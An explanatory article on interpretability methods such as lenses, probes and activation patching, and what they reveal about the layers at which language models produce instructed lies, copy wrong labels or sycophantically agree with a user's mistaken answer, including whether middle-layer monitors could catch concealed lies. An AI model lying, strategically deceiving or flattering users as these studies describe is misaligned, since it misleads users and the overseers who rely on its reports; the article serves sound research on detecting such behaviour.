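# Where in a Language Model's Layers a Deceptive Answer Is Decided

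## What it means for an answer to be decided at a layer

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the input through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, in a fixed order. These models sometimes give a false answer to a question they can answer correctly. The prompt may ask for a lie, the user may have voiced a mistaken belief, or a false answer may serve a goal that the prompt sets. Researchers can inspect the numbers that pass from one layer to the next to investigate where in the stack the false answer replaces the true one.

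This question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computation relates to its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field with a focus on safety. The question matters in practice because it affects whether a monitor could detect a lie that the output conceals. A monitor that reads the middle layers could do so if those layers hold the correct answer and the last ones replace it, but not if the false answer ranks highest at every layer.

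### From prompt to next token

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) studies six open models whose vocabularies range from about 128,000 to 201,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (1,600 in the largest GPT-2), and the vector at each token position then passes up through the layers.

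A layer has two parts. Its attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, so the position where the answer is due can draw on the word "Australia", or on an instruction to lie that came several lines before. Its MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network) works on each position separately and does much of the retrieval of stored facts. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running total is called the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ as

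$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector and the other terms are what each layer's attention heads and MLP block have added so far. It matters for lying that this is a sum. A late layer need not erase the correct answer in order to change the output; it only has to add something that outweighs it.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. All of this is one forward pass, and it yields one token. The model appends that token to the text and starts again. A forward pass runs every layer whether the answer is true or false, easy or hard, which makes it hard to compare layers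 with human reaction times.

### Reading a layer as if it were the last

Every layer writes to the same stream, so nothing prevents a researcher from applying the final step early. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*, and named it the logit lens. The formula, as Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, give it, is

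$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

with $W_U$ the unembedding matrix and LayerNorm the rescaling. In words: take the running total as it stands after layer ℓ, pretend that the remaining layers add nothing, and see which token would win. The lens answers the question of what the model would output if it stopped here.

In GPT-2, the lens often showed nonsense or shallow guesses in early layers, then a fair guess in middle layers that later layers refined. But in one example from the same post, where the text repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma" and the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. The information had been available all along in some form that the lens could not display.

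The logit lens's main weakness is that middle layers need not store information in the format the output step requires. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) measured the resulting errors in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically put too much probability on some words, a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, a small and a large model from another family differed by only 0.0068 bits.

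Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a small learned correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates from the layer's format to the final one, and the constant $b_\ell$ stands in for what the later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues fitted both so that each layer's reading came as close as possible to the model's final output, whether or not that output was true. The tuned lens therefore serves a slightly different purpose, which is to predict the model's final output from this layer's state.

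That difference can mislead a study of lies. A tuned lens that shows the false answer at layer 15 may be predicting the model's later output rather than reading an answer already present at that layer. Barez and colleagues report evidence that the tuned lens skips over intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the plain logit lens because it studies how close each layer is to a state from which the answer can be read directly. A tuned lens might also make the true answer seem to persist through more layers than it does, if its correction was fitted to ordinary text, where a state that contains the right answer usually leads to the right answer. Neither lens establishes what information the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the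 output depends on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

### Probes

Researchers use linear probes to look for properties that are not candidate next tokens, such as whether a statement is true or whether the prompt asks for a lie. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations (the numbers in the vector) and outputs a category. Researchers collect activations from labelled examples, fit the weights on some of them and test the probe on the rest. High accuracy at layer 12 means that someone could recover the property from that layer's activations.

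A probe may detect a property at a layer even if the model never uses that information, which could be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the property. If all the training prompts for a lying probe contain the word "lie", the probe could be detecting that word. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task as a partial safeguard. Researchers give the inputs random labels, train the same kind of probe on them, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A small difference suggests that the probe is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels.

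A stronger check is amnesic probing, in which the researcher removes the property by subtracting the component of the activations along the probe's direction, then continues the forward pass. If the answer changes, the removed information mattered. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because the same information may be encoded elsewhere in the model.

### Changing a layer and watching the answer

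Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations in one run with the corresponding activations from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the model first runs on "The Louvre is in" and its activations are saved. The model then runs on "The Colosseum is in" with some of the saved activations substituted, to test whether its answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". For studying lying, the natural choice is two prompts that match word for word except that one calls for an honest answer and the other for a lie.

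Pasting honest activations into the lying run tests whether they are sufficient to bring the true answer back, while pasting lying activations into the honest run tests whether the honest ones were necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If an answer needs two components, restoring only one does not bring it back, but damaging either one removes it. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, and damaging only one does not remove it.

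A common score is the share of the gap that the patch closes, for which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the formula

$$\text{Effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupt}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Suppose the true answer has probability 0.90 in the honest run, 0.10 in the lying run and 0.70 in the lying run after the patch. The patch raises the probability by 0.60, and the gap between the honest and lying runs is 0.80, so the effect is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

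Patching tests whether a layer's state causally affects the answer, which lenses and probes do not. However, a patch at layer 20 includes everything that layers 1 to 19 contributed to the patched state. If pasting in the honest state at layer 20 restores the truth, the difference between honesty and lying was present by that layer, but it may have arisen earlier, for example at layer 8. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt could also change the conclusion of a patching experiment.

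Ablation, a blunter related method, tests whether a behaviour needs a component. The researcher sets the component's output to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and checks whether the behaviour survives. But zero is not a neutral value to the layers above. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, classes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction, meaning that it feeds the model a state unlike any that arises in normal use. If the behaviour disappears, the cause may be this unusual state rather than the loss of what the component contributes. Ablation can also make an important head look nearly dispensable, because some models contain backup heads that take over when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which this compensation offset about 70% of the loss.

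### Four events that "decided" can mean

In one sense the answer is decided before the first layer runs, because the weights and the prompt fix the final probabilities and leave only any random draw from them open. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show formally in *Lexical Reference Frames* that a reading tool that used all the remaining layers and the full context would return the model's output at every depth, so it could not distinguish one depth from another. Saying that a model "decides at layer 20" must therefore mean something narrower than that the answer could not have been different from layer 20 on.

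"Decided at a layer" can mean that the model has encoded the instruction or motive by that layer. From there on, the activations differ according to whether the prompt calls for honesty or a lie, and a probe can tell the two apart. This meaning requires specifying the token position as well as the layer, because a model can encode "lie" early on at the position of the word itself, while the position where the answer is due doesn't contain that information until an attention head copies it there.

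Saying that an answer is decided at a layer can mean that the layer represents the truth, so that a probe or lens can recover the correct answer from it. Recovering the correct answer does not show which answer the model is more likely to output.

Saying that a deceptive answer is decided at a layer often means that a lens starts to give the false answer more probability than the true one at that layer. If the true answer is more probable in the middle layers and the false one replaces it in later layers, the pattern is an override. A lie doesn't have to show this pattern, since the false answer could be more probable from the beginning.

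An answer can also be called decided at the layer where the preference stops changing. For ordinary text, Hu defines the settling layer as the earliest layer from which the lens's top token remains the same as the final one. For a question with one true and one false candidate, the comparison can be limited to those two, so that the settling layer is the earliest layer from which the final answer stays ahead of its rival. This layer can never be later than Hu's, because a token that is ahead of the rest of the vocabulary is also ahead of its rival.

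### An invented example

Take an imaginary model with 32 layers and the prompt "Answer with a lie. The capital of Australia is". The true answer is Canberra, and the model outputs Sydney. Assume that each city is a single token. (With longer answers, researchers usually have to compare the first token at which the candidates differ.) At each layer the logit lens gives both cities a score, and the difference between the scores is the log-odds of Canberra over Sydney:

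$$\Delta_\ell = \text{logit}_\ell(\text{Canberra}) - \text{logit}_\ell(\text{Sydney}) = \ln \frac{p_\ell(\text{Canberra})}{p_\ell(\text{Sydney})}$$

Positive values favour Canberra and negative ones Sydney. All the figures below are made up.

| Layer | Depth | Log-odds | More probable city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% | −0.3 | Sydney, 1.3 times |
| 16 | 50% | +2.4 | Canberra, 11 times |
| 22 | 69% | +0.6 | Canberra, 1.8 times |
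| 23 | 72% | −0.4 | Sydney, 1.5 times |
| 24 | 75% | +0.2 | Canberra, 1.2 times |
| 25 | 78% | −1.1 | Sydney, 3 times |
| 32 | 100% | −3.8 | Sydney, 45 times |

Suppose that Canberra leads at every layer from 16 to 22, Sydney leads at layer 23, Canberra leads again at layer 24, and Sydney leads at every layer from 25 on. The truth is then readable by layer 16 at the latest. The preference turns false at layer 23, where Sydney first overtakes an established lead, and turns false for good at layer 25, the settling layer. Suppose also that a probe separates lying prompts from honest ones from layer 6 onward. The question "Where did the model decide to lie?" then has at least three defensible answers, layers 6, 23 and 25, which range from 19% to 78% of the way through the stack.

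Sydney's small lead at layer 8 should not count as an early lie, because it may only reflect that people write about Sydney more. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens on four open models and found that early layers mostly predict common words. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens in the language, compared with about a third at the output, and later layers changed almost 80% of those early predictions. A rule that picks the first layer where the false answer leads would wrongly pick layer 8.

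Sampling too few layers can also misplace the decision. A researcher who read only every fourth layer would find Canberra ahead at layer 24 and Sydney ahead at layer 28, miss the reversal in between, and put both the turn and the settling at layer 28. Percentages also depend on how layers are numbered. Hu numbers them from zero and divides by the highest number, which puts the 25th of 32 layers at 77%.

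### How much a settling layer depends on the tool

The choice of lens can shift the layer at which an answer appears decided by much more than that. Gu and colleagues built a tool that runs a layer's state through the model's own remaining layers but blocks the exchange of information among earlier tokens. In one example from OLMo3-7B, which has 32 layers, the next word was "Guardian". They checked every fourth layer and could read the word from layer 16 with their tool, from layer 20 with another recent method, and only from layer 24 with the logit lens. Across about eight thousand positions, the reading was settled for the last 81% of the layers on average with their tool, and for the last 11% with the logit lens.

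Both figures can be correct. One shows roughly when the state contains enough for the rest of the model to reach the answer, and the other shows when the answer is put into the output format. A late settling layer under the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that the choice came late.

Tokens also often settle late when no deception is involved. Hu ran the logit lens on six models as they wrote about metallic glasses, machine learning and films. In five of the six, more than half of all tokens settled in the top quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in a base version of Llama 3.1 to 85% in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. A lie that settles at 78% depth would therefore not be unusual in most of these models. To learn anything about lying, researchers have to compare the lie with an honest answer to the same question, using the same model and the same lens.

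The layer at which an answer counts as decided also depends on the criterion. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) counts an answer as settled when the layer's whole distribution comes within a set distance of the final layer's. By this measure, an answer can remain unsettled after its top token is fixed, because the probabilities of other tokens are still shifting.

Patching offers a check that doesn't use a lens. Gupta and colleagues took the state at the answer position from a task with the options "positive" and "negative" and pasted it into a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they patched early layers, Pythia-6.9B still answered with one of the four letters. Past a transition layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". That layer closely matched the one the tuned lens had indicated, which is some evidence that lens readings track a real change in the computation. However,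 the match only confirms when the model has assembled the permitted options. The model chose between them later, and that choice determines whether an answer is a lie.

### Kinds of falsehood

A false answer can have several origins, and the same lens curve may mean different things for each.

Van Duijn and colleagues define hallucination as plausible-sounding but factually incorrect content. In the simplest case, the model has no better answer to give. An instructed lie is a false answer that the prompt asks for, given by a model that answers correctly when asked to be honest. Sycophancy is agreement with a belief the user has stated, even though the model answers correctly when the user states no belief.

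Two broader terms cut across these. A reflexive falsehood is a false output that a cue triggers regardless of what the listener will come to believe, as when a model copies the pattern of wrong answers in its prompt. Strategic deception is a false or misleading output that the model produces because of the belief it will cause in someone else. For example, a model playing a seller might hide a defect from a buyer who does not know of it but admit it to one who does. How much a falsehood must depend on the listener's beliefs to count as strategic is open to argument.

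The usual test for a lie compares two runs. Researchers also ask the model the question with a request for honesty, or without the user's opinion or the misleading examples, and they count the false answer as a lie only if the model gets this control question right. Halawi and colleagues rely on the same contrast when they conjecture that a model with wrong examples in its prompt "knows" the right answer and "says" the wrong one. The test screens out ignorance imperfectly, because a model that guesses at random on a true-or-false question passes half the time. A careful study therefore asks more than once and in different words. The test also can't establish motive, because a model that answers the control question correctly can produce either a reflexive falsehood or a strategic deception.

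## Intermediate predictions when a model copies errors or is told to lie

The idea that a model reaches the truth first and replaces it later comes largely from two logit-lens studies. One filled prompts with wrong examples, and the other told models to lie. In both, false answers formed in later layers than true ones. But the studies measured different things, and the second result has a simpler explanation than that lying is harder.

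### Wrong labels in the prompt

Halawi and colleagues used few-shot prompts, which show the model some solved examples and then a new case in the same format. The models classified text, for example by judging whether a film review is positive or which section of a newspaper a story belongs in. The tasks came from fourteen standard datasets and a toy one called Unnatural, in which the model sorts objects into animals, sports, and plants or vegetables. They tested eleven models, from Pythia-410M to GPT-NeoX-20B, including three tuned to follow instructions.

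One version of each prompt had the right label on every example, and the other had the labels rotated by a fixed rule, so that every business story was labeled "Sci/Tech", every science story "World", and so on. A model can learn a rule this consistent, and GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, partly did. Its accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with 40 wrong examples than with 40 right ones. On tasks with more than two classes, it ended up choosing the label given by the false rule about twice as often as it had with no examples.

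Here, accuracy on a two-class task is the share of answers for which the right label's probability exceeds that label's median across the dataset. This offsets a model's general bias toward a word such as "True". It also means that an answer can count as correct at a layer where the right label doesn't rank first.

When the lens was applied at every layer, accuracy in the early layers was similar with right and wrong examples. After that, it kept rising with right examples and fell with wrong ones. Halawi and colleagues call the point of divergence the critical layer, and define it as the layer where the gap in accuracy first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, about halfway through the model's 28 layers. The critical layer varied little between tasks within a model, but considerably between models. It was layer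 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B (28%), in layers 13 to 17 of 32 in Llama-2-7B (41% to 53%), and in layers 10 to 13 of 44 in the instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX (23% to 30%).

If the later layers cause the harm, removing them should improve accuracy. Halawi and colleagues call this effect overthinking and measured it by zeroing everything above a chosen layer. The table gives calibrated accuracy in per cent, averaged over the fourteen datasets.

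| Model | Layers kept | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, cut | Right labels, full model | Right labels, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

GPT-J is ten points more accurate at layer 16 than at the output, so at least ten questions in a hundred must go from correct to incorrect between the two. GPT-J shows an override on at least those questions. The gain in GPT-NeoX is 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.5 on each figure, so it could easily be noise.

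Even in GPT-J, the late layers account for less than half of the harm from wrong examples. At layer 16, the model scored 47.7% with wrong examples and 64.0% with correct ones. That gap of 16.3 points is already 58% of the final gap of 28.1 points. Stopping at layer 16, which is supposed to reduce the harm, therefore does not restore the answers that correct examples would have produced.

A late fall in accuracy, or overthinking, isn't specific to false answers. Halawi and colleagues were surprised that models tended to overthink even when all the examples were right, and that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets. The pattern also depends on wording. They tried fifteen prompt formats for one set of film reviews, and accuracy rose and then fell in ten of them. Four showed no such effect, and the last gave poor results even with right labels. Belrose and colleagues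 also found overthinking in other models using the tuned lens, so it isn't an artifact of the plain logit lens.

### False induction heads

Removing whole layers doesn't show whether their attention heads or their MLP blocks matter. When Halawi and colleagues zeroed only the attention heads above layer 16 in GPT-J, accuracy on prompts with wrongly labeled examples rose to 47.6%, almost as high as when they removed the layers entirely. Zeroing only the MLP blocks left it at 38.0%. This suggests that some heads attend to the examples and copy the wrong labels forward.

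Interpretability researchers already knew of a simpler copying mechanism, the induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever came after it. A false induction head, as Halawi and colleagues define it, does the same with categories. Given "beet", it attends to the labels that followed "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and if those labels were all "sport", it makes "sport" more probable. To find such heads they gave each head $h$ a score:

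$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,\text{same class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{i:\,\text{other class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$$

Here $x$ is the new case, $y_i$ is the label of example $i$, $\text{Att}^h$ is how strongly the head attends from $x$ to $y_i$, and $C$ is the number of classes. A head scores high if it attends to the labels of similar examples and not to the rest. Scores were low in early layers and rose around the critical layer.

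In the main test, Halawi and colleagues removed the five top-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. This closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between right and wrong examples, averaged over the fourteen datasets, and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points when the examples were right. Removing five random heads did little. They had picked the heads using only the toy dataset, so the result doesn't come from fitting the heads to the test. On average, the five heads' output to the residual stream raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's, compared with −0.04 for random sets of heads.

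Still, more than 60% of the gap remains on average, and the reduction varied widely across datasets. It was 32% on a dataset of news topics and 15% on one of sentence pairs. When only half the examples were wrong, the average reduction fell to 15%, and the gap widened on the sentence pairs. Some of the remaining gap may come from heads that the score missed or, as Halawi and colleagues note, from the side effects of zeroing heads.

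These heads sit later than those described in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), where ordinary induction heads appear in the early-middle layers and heads that carry a summary of the task appear only slightly deeper. Halawi and colleagues suggest that a model has to determine an example's class before any head can detect that the example's label is wrong, and that this information only becomes available at the critical layer. This hypothesis would explain the late position and fits the attention patterns, but they did not test it directly.

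### Whether copying errors is lying

A model that labels a beet "sport" after forty examples of vegetables labelled "sport" has arguably followed the prompt. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, make this case with arithmetic prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", studying how models come to answer 7. Given sixteen examples, Gemma-2-9B followed the off-by-one rule 86% of the time. When they replaced the outputs of six attention heads with those from a prompt containing ordinary sums, the model went back to ordinary addition in every case.

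Ye and colleagues describe both experiments as two-step tasks. The model first computes the usual answer $y = g(x)$, such as the sum or the true topic of a news story, and then applies a change $z = f(y)$ that it has inferred from the examples. The same six heads also helped with shifting the letter of a multiple-choice answer, with a Caesar cipher and with addition in base 8. A model doing base-8 addition isn't lying just because it computes the base-10 sum first. In Llama-2-7B the corresponding heads were in the top layers, 29 to 31, even though no deception was involved. Ye and colleagues warn that zeroing such heads to make a model more truthful could damage useful skills.

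Halawi and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They reasoned that if the model merely learned new names for the classes, it shouldn't matter whether the names meant anything. They replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in the film reviews and ran the lens again on prompts with wrong labels. Middle layers beat chance with the meaningful labels but not with the letters, so the meaning of the labels does matter. But the two-step account also predicts this, because a glowing review suggests the word "Positive", but not "A", before the model uses the examples.

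Random labels are harder to explain this way, because the prompt contains no rule to infer, yet GPT-J still lost 15 points of accuracy with 40 examples. Some of the effect must come from copying similar examples, which is worse than learning a rule but no closer to deceit.

The wrong-label experiments are evidence about reflexive falsehood at most, because the setup gives the model no one to mislead. They do support an order of processing in which a default answer forms first and the demands of the prompt then change it. The same order appears where truth isn't at issue. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) follows the probability of a single word in a 28-layer model that has been told not to use it. That probability stays near zero until the last six layers, with or without the instruction. It then climbs, peaking around layer 25 and dropping again if the model is going to obey, and continuing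 to climb if it is going to fail. A researcher who saw that peak and drop in a study of lying would probably call it suppression of the truth. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) applies the same lens to agreement with a user's mistaken opinion, which is a better candidate for something like lying than copying wrong labels is.

### Entropy and divergence in instructed lies

Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, studied falsehoods that the prompt explicitly requests. They started from the finding that lying takes people more effort and time than telling the truth, and looked for something comparable inside a model. They gave the model unfinished statements, such as one about the capital of France, and told it to complete each one truthfully or with a lie. They kept only the statements that the model completed as instructed in both cases. They applied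 the lens at the last position before the answer and compared the two conditions layer by layer. Their main model was zephyr-7b-beta, a seven-billion-parameter chat model.

The simplest of their measures is the probability that each layer gives to the token the model eventually outputs. The next is entropy, which measures how spread out a layer's distribution is:

$$H_\ell = -\sum_{v} p_\ell(v) \log_2 p_\ell(v)$$

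The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is 0 bits. Two equally likely tokens give 1 bit, and eight give 3 bits. This is Shannon's formula, one of a family of entropy measures. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) explains that other measures in the family put more weight on rare events or on the most probable ones, so a difference in entropy can depend partly on how a measure treats the many unlikely tokens.

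The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a layer's distribution still is from the final one, where $L$ is the last layer:

$$D_\ell = \sum_{v} p_L(v) \log_2 \frac{p_L(v)}{p_\ell(v)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. It grows when the layer gives little probability to tokens that the output will favour.

All three measures differed between truths and lies. When zephyr told the truth, the probability of its eventual answer rose in earlier layers and ended higher, and entropy was lower from the middle layers on. The KL divergence started higher for truths than for lies, but fell earlier and faster. Dombrowski and Corlouer conclude that models converge more quickly on their output when they tell the truth.

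That the divergence starts higher for truths looks odd, but it follows almost automatically from the entropy result. Suppose an early layer spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Then

$$D_\ell = \log_2 V - H_L$$

so the lower the entropy of the final output, the further away the early layer must be. Real early layers aren't flat, since they favour common words, but the same arithmetic pushes in the same direction. The three measures are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence. A final distribution with one sharp peak will affect all of them.

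The pattern held in two Llama chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, with the tuned lens in place of the logit lens, and with other wordings of the instruction. It was stronger on a dataset about cities and much weaker on statements adapted from FreebaseQA, a collection of trivia questions. Dombrowski and Corlouer suggest that the model was less confident in the correct answers on FreebaseQA, since it completed far fewer of these statements correctly when asked to. If so, the honest distribution was spread over several guesses, so the lying distribution could not differ from it as much.

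They call their analysis exploratory. It relies on descriptive statistics, mainly medians and quartiles, without hypothesis tests. They also note that the measures depend on how a model splits words into tokens, which has nothing to do with honesty.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of lying, because the two conditions differ in both and the selection kept only successful lies. An instruction to lie might flatten the distribution even when the model disobeys it. *Representations in Motion* (2026) includes the missing group, runs in which a model was instructed to lie but told the truth. These failed lies sat with the successful lies along one direction in the activations and with the honest answers along another. A classifier that used projections onto three such directions could sort runs into the three groups with 90% accuracy, where chance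 is 33%. The instruction and the outcome evidently leave separate traces in the activations. Entropy could be checked in a similar way, and if failed lies turned out to have distributions as flat as successful ones, the instruction would explain the flatness.

### One true answer and many false ones

*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) describes earlier research as having shown that lies have "a more complex signature" in terms of information. Slower convergence on a lie may reflect the number of possible false answers rather than greater difficulty. For example, a model that has fully committed to lying about the capital of Australia still has to select one of many wrong cities, while an honest model has only one possible answer.

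Suppose that only nine answers are possible, Canberra and eight wrong cities, and that the model is equally committed in both conditions. When honest, it gives Canberra 96% and each wrong city 0.5%. When lying, it gives Canberra 4% and each wrong city 12%. The entropy of each distribution splits into two parts:

$$H = h(q) + q \cdot H_{\text{false}}$$

Here $q$ is the total probability of the false answers, $h(q)$ is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be false, and $H_{\text{false}}$ is the uncertainty about which false answer it will be. With eight equally likely false cities, $H_{\text{false}}$ is 3 bits. Since $q$ is 4% in the honest condition and 96% in the lying condition, $h(q)$ is 0.24 bits in both. The honest total is 0.24 + 0.04 × 3 = 0.36 bits, and the lying total is 0.24 + 0.96 × 3 = 3.12 bits. The lying total is almost nine times the honest one, and the whole difference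 comes from the second term, which measures uncertainty about which false city to name.

The same thing can produce an apparent delay. In the invented figures below, the total probability of the kind of answer the model will give rises at the same pace in both runs. In the lying run, the model divides that probability equally among the eight cities through layer 24 and gives Sydney a larger share only after that.

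| Layer | Probability of the intended kind of answer, both runs | Canberra, honest run | Sydney, lying run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| 20 | 80% | 80% | 10% |
| 24 | 96% | 96% | 12% |
| 32 | 96% | 96% | 60% |

The model chose between truth and falsehood at the same depth in the honest and lying runs, and the lying run used the extra layers only to choose a city. Tracking only the final token hides this, because the truth emerges around layer 16 and the lie somewhere after layer 24. The KL divergence also makes the lie look later, since at layer 24 it is already zero in the honest run but still 0.95 bits in the lying run.

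Dombrowski and Corlouer themselves think most of their effect comes from the larger number of possible lies, and they recommend experiments with only two choices. The blog post *Open Source LLMs Can Now Actively Lie* raises the same possibility about output probabilities. In its 50 generations, the probabilities of tokens in truths and lies overlapped heavily, and those in the lies were if anything slightly more peaked. The true words perhaps had an advantage, but only where the two versions differed. Most words in a long answer are the same whether it is true or false, which would hide any difference on the few that change.

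In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) give one example of the many-lies effect in a real model. They told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia and applied the lens at tokens before the answer. At one position, the late layers favoured Canberra, with an entropy of about 2. At another, among the tokens that the chat format inserts, the lens showed New York, Sydney and Perth as candidates, with an entropy of about 6.

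One way to test the objection would be to ask a question whose honest answers are the same as the possible lies, such as "Name an Australian city that is not the capital." If "Sydney" settled as late when it was an honest answer as when it was a lie, falsehood would not be the cause of the delay. Another way would be to add up the probability of all the false answers at each layer, as the second column of the table does, instead of following individual tokens.

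### Lies with only one possible form

A true-or-false question has exactly one true answer and one false one, so neither condition gains an advantage from having more possible answers. Several other studies use such questions, including one earlier than Dombrowski and Corlouer's, but none applies the same measures to them.

*Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) contains the closest analysis to a lens study. It measures how much each layer's attention output adds directly to the difference between the logits of "True" and "False". In this 80-layer model, layers before 40 contributed almost nothing, layers 40 to 45 contributed some, and layers 45 to 75 (56% to 94% depth) contributed most. These ranges are the same for honest and lying runs, so they show no delay for lies, although ranges this wide could hide a difference of several layers.

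*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses linear probes to predict whether the model will output "True" or "False". Under both honest and deceptive instructions, probe accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B (44% of the way up) and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B (50%). This makes it less likely that the model takes more layers to arrive at a lie when only one lie is available. The result is still compatible with slower convergence in the lens readings, because a probe can detect an answer well before a lens does.

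The finding that truth comes first and falsehood later has held up better than the finding of a delay. *Iterative Refinement Stages of Lying in LLMs* reduces the activations of Llama-2-7b-chat to a few main directions and compares how true and false statements separate under each instruction. Honest and lying prompts moved apart around layers 8 and 9 of 32. True and false statements separated around layers 13 and 14, at first in the same direction under both instructions. Under the lying prompt, that direction rotated over the next few layers and was reversed by about layer 19. The same stages appeared in other model families, except that a small Qwen model, which never lied when told to, did not show the reversal. The Llama results are harder to interpret because the model often began its lies with stage directions such as "*wink wink*" before it got to "true" or "false", so the activations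 did not always come from just before the answer.

Two-answer tasks avoid the problem of many possible lies, but they also make an override more likely. To answer true-or-false questions wrongly every time, a model first has to work out the right answer, since guessing would make it right about half the time. When asked an open question about Australia's capital, it can name Sydney because Sydney is a well-known Australian city, and it only needs to know enough about Canberra to avoid it. A truth-first result on true-or-false questions therefore doesn't necessarily apply to lies in free text.

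Word preferences can interfere even with two options, because a model may favour "True" over "False" whatever the question. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, avoids this with a game in which a model should tell a secret bit, 0 or 1, to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. The prompt assigns each value a letter, and the letters change on every trial, so a fixed preference can't be mistaken for a decision. In his main experiments, he reads the layers with probes. A logit lens on the same game could compare how quickly predictions settle on honest and false letters, since every trial offers one of each.

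## Intermediate predictions when a model agrees with a user's mistake

If a model answers C to a question, but answers B when the user adds "I believe the right answer is B", the change comes from a social cue. The user has not asked the model to lie or given it a pattern of errors to copy. The experiments below do not vary what the user will come to believe, so they are more relevant to reflexive falsehood than to strategic deception.

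The cue could override the true answer, C, so that C is the top prediction in the middle layers and B replaces it in later ones. Or it could keep C from becoming the top prediction at any layer.

### How often models agree

*When Truth Is Overridden* tests seven models of similar size, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question across 57 academic subjects. The models answered each question first on its own, then with an opening sentence in which the user endorsed a randomly chosen wrong option. With that sentence added, they chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%.

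That rate covers all questions, including those a model would have got wrong anyway. A model that guessed at random would agree with the user 25% of the time. Even on questions that a model can answer, the rate mixes how firmly it held the answer with how strongly the opinion moved it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two:

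$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}$$

Each gap is the log-odds of the model's own answer over the suggested one, first without the suggestion and then with it. If the model's own answer is C and the suggestion shifts the log-odds by 2 toward B, the model switches to B if C led by 1 but keeps C if it led by 3. One model can therefore agree less often than another even when the user's claim shifts both by the same amount.

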